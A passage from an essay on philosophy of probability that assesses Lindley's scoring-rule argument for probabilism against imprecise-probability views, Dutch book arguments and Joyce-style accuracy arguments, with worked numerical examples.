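where P stands for the transformed credence. Molinari also derives two other rules, both from a set of axioms by the logician Jeff Paris. Logical truths get 1 and logical falsehoods 0, and if A entails B, then B's transformed value is at least as high as A's. If each probability corresponds to exactly one credence, obeying these rules is also enough to avoid domination. The theorem covers only unconditional credences, because the meaning of conditional probability is itself disputed in these logics.

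The change of logic makes some belief functions admissible. In a logic with gaps, where A may be neither true nor false, an agent can admissibly give 0.3 to A and 0.3 to not-A, with the missing 0.4 representing the probability of a gap. The agent can even give 0 to both, but this expresses certainty that A has no truth value, rather than a lack of evidence about A. The change therefore does little to help an advocate of belief functions who wants to express ignorance about tomorrow's rain, since it will either rain or not.

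Fuzzy logic raises a harder problem because it allows intermediate truth values. If "this soup is hot" is true to degree 0.7, neither f(x,1) nor f(x,0) is the right penalty. A scoring rule would need another function for each intermediate degree of truth, but Lindley's transform uses only the slopes of f(x,1) and f(x,0). Molinari leaves open whether a suitable transform exists. Lindley's theorem counts against the maximum rule for handling uncertainty about ordinary facts, but it doesn't apply to fuzzy logic as a theory of vagueness.

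### Intervals instead of single numbers

Perhaps the most serious rival is imprecise probability, which drops the requirement of one number per statement. Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, called the rules of probability uncontroversial for anyone who has precise probabilities. He objected to the "dogma of precision", the assumption that an agent always has a single rate at which it will bet either on or against a statement. He asks what precise probability you would give to drawing a red ball from an urn of coloured balls about which you know nothing else. Any exact answer seems to imply more knowledge than you have.

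Walley's alternative is a pair of numbers. The *lower probability* of a statement is, roughly, the highest price at which an agent will buy a ticket on it, and the *upper probability* is the lowest price at which it will sell one. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025), a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain between 50% and 70%. Such a forecaster would buy a ticket on rain at 0.5, sell one at 0.7, and do neither at prices in between.

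Walley points out that belief functions are mathematically a special kind of lower probability, so the ignorant agent's two zeros can be read as lower probabilities. If A and not-A both have a lower probability of 0, the upper probability of A is 1, and the agent's opinion about A is the whole interval from 0 to 1. Lindley's game scores the lower ends of these intervals as though they were the agent's best single numbers. An advocate of intervals can agree that 0 and 0 would be terrible credences but deny that they are the agent's credences.

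A different game could score the intervals themselves, but Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) proved in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* that no real-valued score for lower and upper probabilities is strictly proper. For continuous scores, we can see why by counting dimensions. An interval for one event receives one penalty if the event happens and another if it doesn't. Suppose no interval dominates another and no two have the same pair of penalties. Then no two intervals can share the first penalty, because the one with the smaller second penalty would dominate. The first penalty alone would therefore identify the interval. But it takes two numbers to specify an interval, and any continuous function that turns two numbers into one gives some different pairs the same value. So some forecasters could announce a different interval and do at least as well in both cases.

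A score from epidemiology shows the problem. Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, describes how the Delphi group, which ran a hub for COVID-19 forecasts in the United States, penalized intervals by their width plus a multiple of the distance by which the truth fell outside them. We can apply this penalty to rain, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, with a multiple of 4. Whether or not it rains, the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.6 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.4, while the interval from 0 to 1 gets a penalty of 1. A forecaster whose honest opinion is the narrower interval therefore does better by reporting the wider one, which amounts to claiming to know nothing about whether it will rain.

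In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the impossibility theorem to argue that the philosopher James Joyce cannot keep both his view that accuracy makes credences rational and his view that rational credences may be imprecise. Seidenfeld and his co-authors gave up the single real-valued penalty. For forecasts of one event, they used a score that compares forecasts on one criterion before another.

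Konek keeps real-valued penalties but questions the need for strict properness. If a forecaster is too afraid of error to say anything useful, a score that encourages a slightly narrower interval might help. Konek also scores the set of gambles an agent is willing to accept, rather than a pair of numbers. The agent errs by accepting a gamble that loses or declining one that wins. The total penalty adds up these errors over all possible gambles, with larger penalties for larger accepted losses or missed gains.

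Intervals emerge when the first kind of error counts more. Suppose an accepted loss counts twice as much as a missed gain of the same size, and an agent weights heads and tails equally. Buying a ticket that pays 1 on heads at price q risks a loss of q against a gain of 1 − q, so the agent should buy only if 2q ≤ 1 − q, or q ≤ 1/3. The same holds for tails, and buying tails at 1/3 amounts to selling heads at 2/3. The agent's lower and upper probabilities for heads are therefore 1/3 and 2/3, even though it weights the two outcomes equally.

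Konek follows Lindley's method of looking for small changes that lower the penalty in every case, and the result is similar to Lindley's. In Konek's example, with three possible outcomes, each admissible set of gambles corresponds to a set of positive weights on the outcomes, which amounts to a probability. Once the penalties are fixed, the agent with the coin cannot choose the width of its interval. To get an interval from 0.4 to 0.6 with the same even weighting, we would have to reduce the ratio of the two penalties from 2 to 1.5.

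Konek therefore aims to show something weaker, that for every coherent set of acceptable gambles, some penalty makes that set admissible and no incoherent set admissible. For three outcomes, Konek constructs penalties that make coherent sets from a broad class admissible. The second part of the guarantee, that no incoherent set is admissible, rests on two conjectures that Konek does not prove.

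## Is it a better argument than Dutch books and accuracy arguments?

According to the Dutch book argument, an agent who breaks the rules of probability loses money whatever happens. According to the accuracy argument that Joyce published in 1998, such an agent's credences are needlessly far from the truth whatever happens. Both arguments aim to show that rational credences are probabilities, whereas Lindley shows only that a formula turns them into probabilities. Whether his argument is better depends on the assumptions the other two need to reach their stronger conclusion.

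### Bets and penalties

In the betting argument, the number the agent states is a price. In Lindley's game, as Nau's comparison with a bookmaker showed, the price is P(x), which depends on both the stated number x and the scoring rule. For example, an agent who states 0.6 for A and 0.6 for not-A under the lopsided penalty is acting on a price of 0.5 for each. An opponent who mistook the 0.6s for prices would expect a sure profit of 0.2, but the agent has not offered to trade at 0.6.

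Unlike a Dutch book, a scoring rule needs no opponent, but the agent must care about the penalty. De Finetti used money to make the agent care, for example by tying a geologist's fee to the score of a forecast about an oil well. Without an arrangement like this, an agent could accept that 0.52 is a worse score than 0.50 and not mind.

The other premises match closely. The betting argument assumes that an agent who finds each of several bets acceptable will accept them all together. Adding the scores plays the same role in Lindley's argument, because it makes the effect of changing one credence independent of the other credences.

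Alexander Pruss's *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism* describes an agent who rejects the betting assumption. It values a gamble by starting from the worst payoff. For each step up to the next possible payoff, it adds the size of the step times its credence that the gamble will pay more than the lower amount. Suppose its credences are 0.6 in heads and 0.6 in tails. A ticket that costs 0.6 and pays 1 on heads yields either −0.6 or 0.4, so its value is −0.6 + 1 × 0.6 = 0. The agent is willing to buy this ticket, and likewise one on tails. But the two tickets together yield −0.2 for certain, so the agent values the pair at −0.2 and refuses it. The agent therefore escapes the Dutch book, and would presumably see no more reason to add up penalties than to add up bets.

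The betting argument also assumes that the agent buys and sells at the same price. The corresponding assumption in Lindley's argument is that penalties are smooth, as Nau's treatment of penalties with sudden changes of slope shows. Suppose the penalty's slope just below a credence of 0.5 is 1 if the statement is false and −2 if it is true, and just above 0.5 the slopes are 2 and −1. The transform is then 1/3 just below 0.5 and 2/3 just above. An agent who stays at 0.5 is like a bookmaker who buys tickets at 1/3 and sells them at 2/3. Admissibility now requires only that some set of probabilities fits between the agent's buying and selling prices. Anyone who objects to naming a single betting price can therefore object to smooth penalties for the same reason.

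Lindley's argument mainly helps people who dislike the Dutch book argument's reliance on an opponent who bets against the agent. It offers little to someone who rejects the Dutch book argument because of how it combines bets or because it requires a single price for each bet.

### Accuracy instead of money

Joyce's argument removes the payment as well as the opponent. The penalty measures inaccuracy, the distance between the agent's credences and the truth. *Accuracy and Coherence*, Joyce's 2009 revision of the argument, stresses that believers do not choose their credences to earn a good score. The score is a standard anyone can use to judge how good the credences are, so the agent's attitude to the penalty doesn't matter.

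In 1998 Joyce set out conditions that a reasonable measure of inaccuracy should meet. He proved that, under every measure that meets them, for any credences that break the rules of probability, some set of probabilities is more accurate in every possible case. He also claimed that no set of probabilities can be beaten in this way, but in 2009 he conceded that he had not adequately defended this claim.

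The conditions were strong. One of them requires that if two sets of credences are equally inaccurate, moving a given fraction of the way from the first to the second gives the same inaccuracy as moving that fraction of the way from the second to the first.

Suppose a plant turns out white, and two people were right about white but not about red and pink. One gave red 1 and pink 0. The other gave each colour 0.707, which is equally bad under the squared penalty. If each person moves their numbers a quarter of the way towards the other's, both end up with a penalty of about 0.89, as the condition requires. Under the cubic penalty, the second person would have to give each colour 0.794 to be as inaccurate as the first. The same moves lead to unequal penalties, 0.861 for the first person and 0.815 for the second.

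Norton points out in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities* that if the penalty is a power of the error, only the square passes this test. Joyce later accepted that his critics' objections to the condition had merit.

The later form of the accuracy argument replaces these conditions with three others. Predd and his colleagues proved in 2009 that if the scoring rule is strictly proper and continuous and the total is additive, then some set of probabilities beats any rule-breaking credences in every case. Their proof generalises de Finetti's move to the nearest point. Leonard Savage had shown that a smooth strictly proper rule has the form

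f(x,1) = g(x) + (1 − x)g'(x),
f(x,0) = g(x) − xg'(x),

where g(x) is the expected penalty of someone who has probability x and states it. For the squared penalty, g(x) = x(1 − x). Someone with probability p who states x instead expects some extra penalty, which for the squared rule is (x − p)². For other proper rules the extra penalty is not a squared distance, but it behaves enough like one that moving to the nearest set of probabilities still lowers the total in every case.

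Joyce observes that much of this was already in Lindley's work. For a proper rule the transform leaves every number unchanged, so Lindley's theorem implies that admissible credences are probabilities, as Lindley briefly noted. Predd and his colleagues added that whenever credences are dominated, some probabilities dominate them. This strengthens the case for adopting probabilities, since it would be odd to criticise an agent for breaking the rules of probability if the only improvements available broke them too.

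In *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity*, Richard Pettigrew then claimed to prove that the total need not be additive, as long as it is continuous and strictly proper. Strictly proper here means that someone with a set of probabilities minimises the expected total only by stating exactly those probabilities. According to Pruss, Pettigrew's proof contained a flaw, but Michael Nielsen and others have since found correct ones.

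Lindley cannot drop additivity in the same way, because undominated credences may then have no link with probability. The non-additive total uv + w, where u, v and w are the squared penalties on "red", "pink" and "coloured", is not a counterexample to Pettigrew's theorem because it is improper. Someone with probability 0.3 for each of red and pink would do better to state 0 for both, which makes uv zero whatever colour appears. Lindley relies on additivity instead of properness, and Pettigrew does the opposite, so neither argument has simply weaker premises than the other.

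### Does strict properness assume the conclusion?

Norton argues that no proof of the necessity of probability can succeed, because its premises must be at least as strong as its conclusion. He finds the hidden assumption of the accuracy arguments in the scoring rule. Statisticians devised strictly proper rules to get honest forecasts from people who already had probabilities. A bias towards probabilities is harmless for that purpose, but not when the question is whether credences should be probabilities at all.

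Norton illustrates the bias with an agent whose credences do not sum to 1 and who uses them to weight the possible penalties. An agent with credence 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A would minimise the weighted squared penalty by stating 0.5 for each, so Norton says the rule rewards the agent for lying.

Taken alone, Norton's general principle would count against every valid deductive argument, because the premises of such an argument are always at least as strong as its conclusion. An argument can still persuade if someone who doubts the conclusion has reason to accept the premises. Joyce offers such a reason. Suppose someone knows that the objective chances of red, pink and white are 1/3 each and knows nothing else relevant. Credences of 1/3 each are surely rational for this person. A similar story is possible for any other set of probabilities, so a scoring rule should never make any of them irrational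 in advance. Joyce adds that credences are defective if some other credences have a better expected score, calculated using the original credences, because the original credences then give the agent a reason not to rely on them. Together the two principles imply strict properness.

Joyce also proved a theorem with a weaker premise, without assuming properness or an additive total. It covers statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "red", "pink" and "white". Scores must be finite and continuous, and must improve when credences move closer to the truth. The remaining premise is that no other set of credences scores at least as well as a set of probabilities in every possible case. The cubic penalty violates this premise, because credences of 0.414 in each colour score better than credences of 1/3 whichever colour is true.

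Both of Joyce's defences assume that every set of probabilities is sometimes permissible and conclude that no other credences ever are. The assumption does not imply the conclusion without the other premises, so the argument isn't circular in the plain sense. But Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew, whom Norton quotes with approval, asked why we should assume that probabilities are sometimes permissible without assuming the same of other credences.

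Pruss imagines an agent with credences of 0.6 in heads and 0.6 in tails who thinks them rational, and so wants them to have whatever protection probabilities have. But under the squared penalty, switching to 0.5 and 0.5 would improve the agent's score whichever way the coin lands. Joyce treats this kind of result as a fault in the scoring rule when the credences are probabilities, and Pruss's agent can do the same when they are not. More generally, Pruss proves that if some non-probabilities are rational and their holders prefer whatever is better in every case, no scoring rule can both protect those credences and make probabilities dominate them.

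This stand-off slightly favours Joyce. He can point to a situation in which credences of 1/3 are plainly right, which is when the agent knows that the chances are 1/3. But nobody can know that the chances of heads and of tails are both 0.6, so an advocate of those credences needs some other reason for thinking them rational.

Pruss's second objection, which does not depend on non-probabilities being rational, questions Joyce's premise that *every* set of probabilities is permissible. Some philosophers think it irrational to give probability 0 to anything possible. If even one set of probabilities, q, is irrational for this reason, the argument fails when totals need not be additive. We can take any continuous, strictly proper total, keep its penalties for probabilities, and give all other credences exactly the penalties that q gets. Anyone with probabilities other than q still expects to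 do worse by stating any credences but their own. But nothing dominates q, so nothing dominates the non-probabilities either.

### Are Lindley's premises weaker?

Lindley never assumes that any particular set of probabilities is permissible, and under the cubic penalty he would tell the geneticist not to state 1/3 for each colour. Ajalloeian, writing in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, bases his revival of the argument on the absence of this assumption. He argues that a representation of uncertainty is rationally admissible if and only if it becomes probabilistic under a transform that the agent's scoring rule uniquely determines. He says the argument avoids begging the question because it does not require strict properness. He also claims that its premises are weaker than those of the standard arguments and that it gives agents more freedom in how they represent uncertainty.

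The claim about premises needs care, because whenever P is increasing we can turn Lindley's rule into a proper one by relabelling. As Nau shows, we only have to replace each number x by q = P(x) and keep the penalties the same. Under the lopsided rule q = 2x/(3 − x), so x = 3q/(2 + q), and the penalties in terms of q are

f*(q,1) = 6(1 − q)²/(2 + q)²,
f*(q,0) = 9q²/(2 + q)².

For someone with probability p, the expected penalty has slope 36(q − p)/(2 + q)³, which is zero only at q = p. The new rule is therefore strictly proper. The agent who used to state 0.6 and 0.6 now states 0.5 and 0.5, and incurs the same penalty as before.

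Relabelling cannot change which choices dominate which. So when P is increasing, we can derive Lindley's result for unconditional credences by relabelling the numbers, applying the theorem about proper rules, and changing the labels back. For smooth rules, strict properness requires that the transform P be increasing and that the agent use the scale on which P(x) = x. Lindley drops only the requirement about the scale, and his conclusion differs from probabilism only in lacking it. In these cases, then, his conclusion is weaker by the same amount as his premises.

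The change still helps against the charge of circularity, because one can state the requirement that P be increasing without mentioning probability. It means that as a credence rises, the penalty added by raising it further if the statement is false keeps growing relative to the penalty removed if the statement is true. A sceptic about probability could accept that as a feature of sensible penalties, whereas the usual definition of a proper rule already refers to someone who has a probability.

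If P is not increasing, relabelling does not work, because credences that incur different penalties can transform to the same probability, as they do under Nau's trigonometric rule. Lindley's step from admissibility to probability still holds for such rules if they meet his conditions, so his premises are weaker here. But Ajalloeian's conclusion also includes the converse, which fails for these rules. Any argument for the full "if and only if" must therefore exclude them, even though they are the clearest cases in which Lindley assumes less.

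A critic would then most obviously challenge the additive total. Pruss calls additivity mainly a simplifying assumption and gives a case against it. Alice and Darin are guessing Bob's age, which is between 0 and 140. Alice gives 0.9 to 77 and 0.1 to 78, Darin gives 0.9 to 27 and 0.1 to 28, and both give 0 to every other single age. They agree about all larger sets of ages, giving 0.9 to each set except the one that contains every age. If Bob is 76, Alice seems closer to the truth, and if he is 26, Darin does. But none of the four ages on which they differ is Bob's age in either case, so any additive total must put the same gap between Alice's penalty and Darin's in both.

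A defender of Lindley can reply that the penalty concerns only whether each statement is true, and that "Bob is 77" is false if he is 76. The credences in the example are also bizarre. But the reply is a view about what makes credences good, and an agent who thinks near misses should count has a reason to reject it.

### Two readings of the conclusion

Molinari takes two answers from the philosopher Michael Titelbaum about what Lindley has shown for an agent whose credences are not probabilities but transform into them. On one view, only comparisons between beliefs matter, such as "Sally believes A more than B", and numbers are a convenient way to represent them. If P is increasing, x and P(x) put statements in the same order, so the geneticist's three credences of 0.414 represent the same beliefs as three probabilities of 1/3. Every rational agent then has either probabilities or something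 equivalent to them. This view requires only that an agent's comparisons fit some set of probabilities.

Comparisons of likelihood may not be enough to describe beliefs. Suppose one geneticist gives red, pink and white probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Both rank all the combinations of colours in the same order of likelihood, yet they would pay different prices for a ticket on red. Lindley's transform preserves this difference as long as we know the scoring rule, much as a thermometer reading is informative once we know the scale. So we can treat the original numbers as just a choice of scale without reducing beliefs to comparisons.

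On the other view, the numbers capture something about belief that comparisons leave out, so a credence of 0.414 is a different state of mind from a credence of 1/3. Lindley's theorem then leaves probabilism unproved. An agent's credences must still obey the laws of probability once transformed, but the theorem gives the geneticist no reason to move from 0.414 to 1/3. The appeal to known chances also becomes persuasive again. If the geneticist knows that the chance of red is 1/3, a credence of 0.414 looks like a mistake about red, and the cubic penalty seems to be at fault.

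Which scoring rule is right also matters more on the second view. If the rule is just part of the game, the agent can look it up, but if the penalty is meant to measure how good credences are in themselves, someone has to say which penalty does so. Aaron Bronfman objected to the accuracy argument that different reasonable rules might each recommend a different improvement on the same credences, so that no single change is better by all of them. Joyce replied that only one rule is the correct measure in any one context. Lindley's argument also needs an answer about which rule is correct, since credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A are dominated under the squared penalty but admissible under the lopsided one.

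### From credences to decisions

An agent whose credences are probabilities need not maximise expected utility, which means choosing the option with the highest average value, weighted by probability. Pruss treats the link between credences and decisions as a separate premise. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails but compares gambles only by their worst outcomes. It will pay nothing for a ticket that pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails, although the ticket's expected value is 0.5. Yet it will never choose a gamble that does worse than another in every case, because that gamble's worst outcome would also be worse. The requirement to avoid dominated gambles therefore doesn't rule out this way of deciding.

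The same caution can affect the numbers an agent states. Someone who is fairly sure that it will rain might play the squared-penalty game for money. Stating 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for no rain would cost 0.02 if it rains and 1.62 if it stays dry. Stating 0.5 for each would cost 0.50 either way, so a player who cares only about the worst case will do that. These numbers are admissible and obey the rules of probability, but they don't express the player's opinion about the weather. We can read opinions off the stated numbers only if we assume that the player weighs the possible penalties by their probabilities, and avoiding dominated choices does not require that. Ramsey and Savage derived expected utility from stronger assumptions about an agent's preferences among risky options in general.
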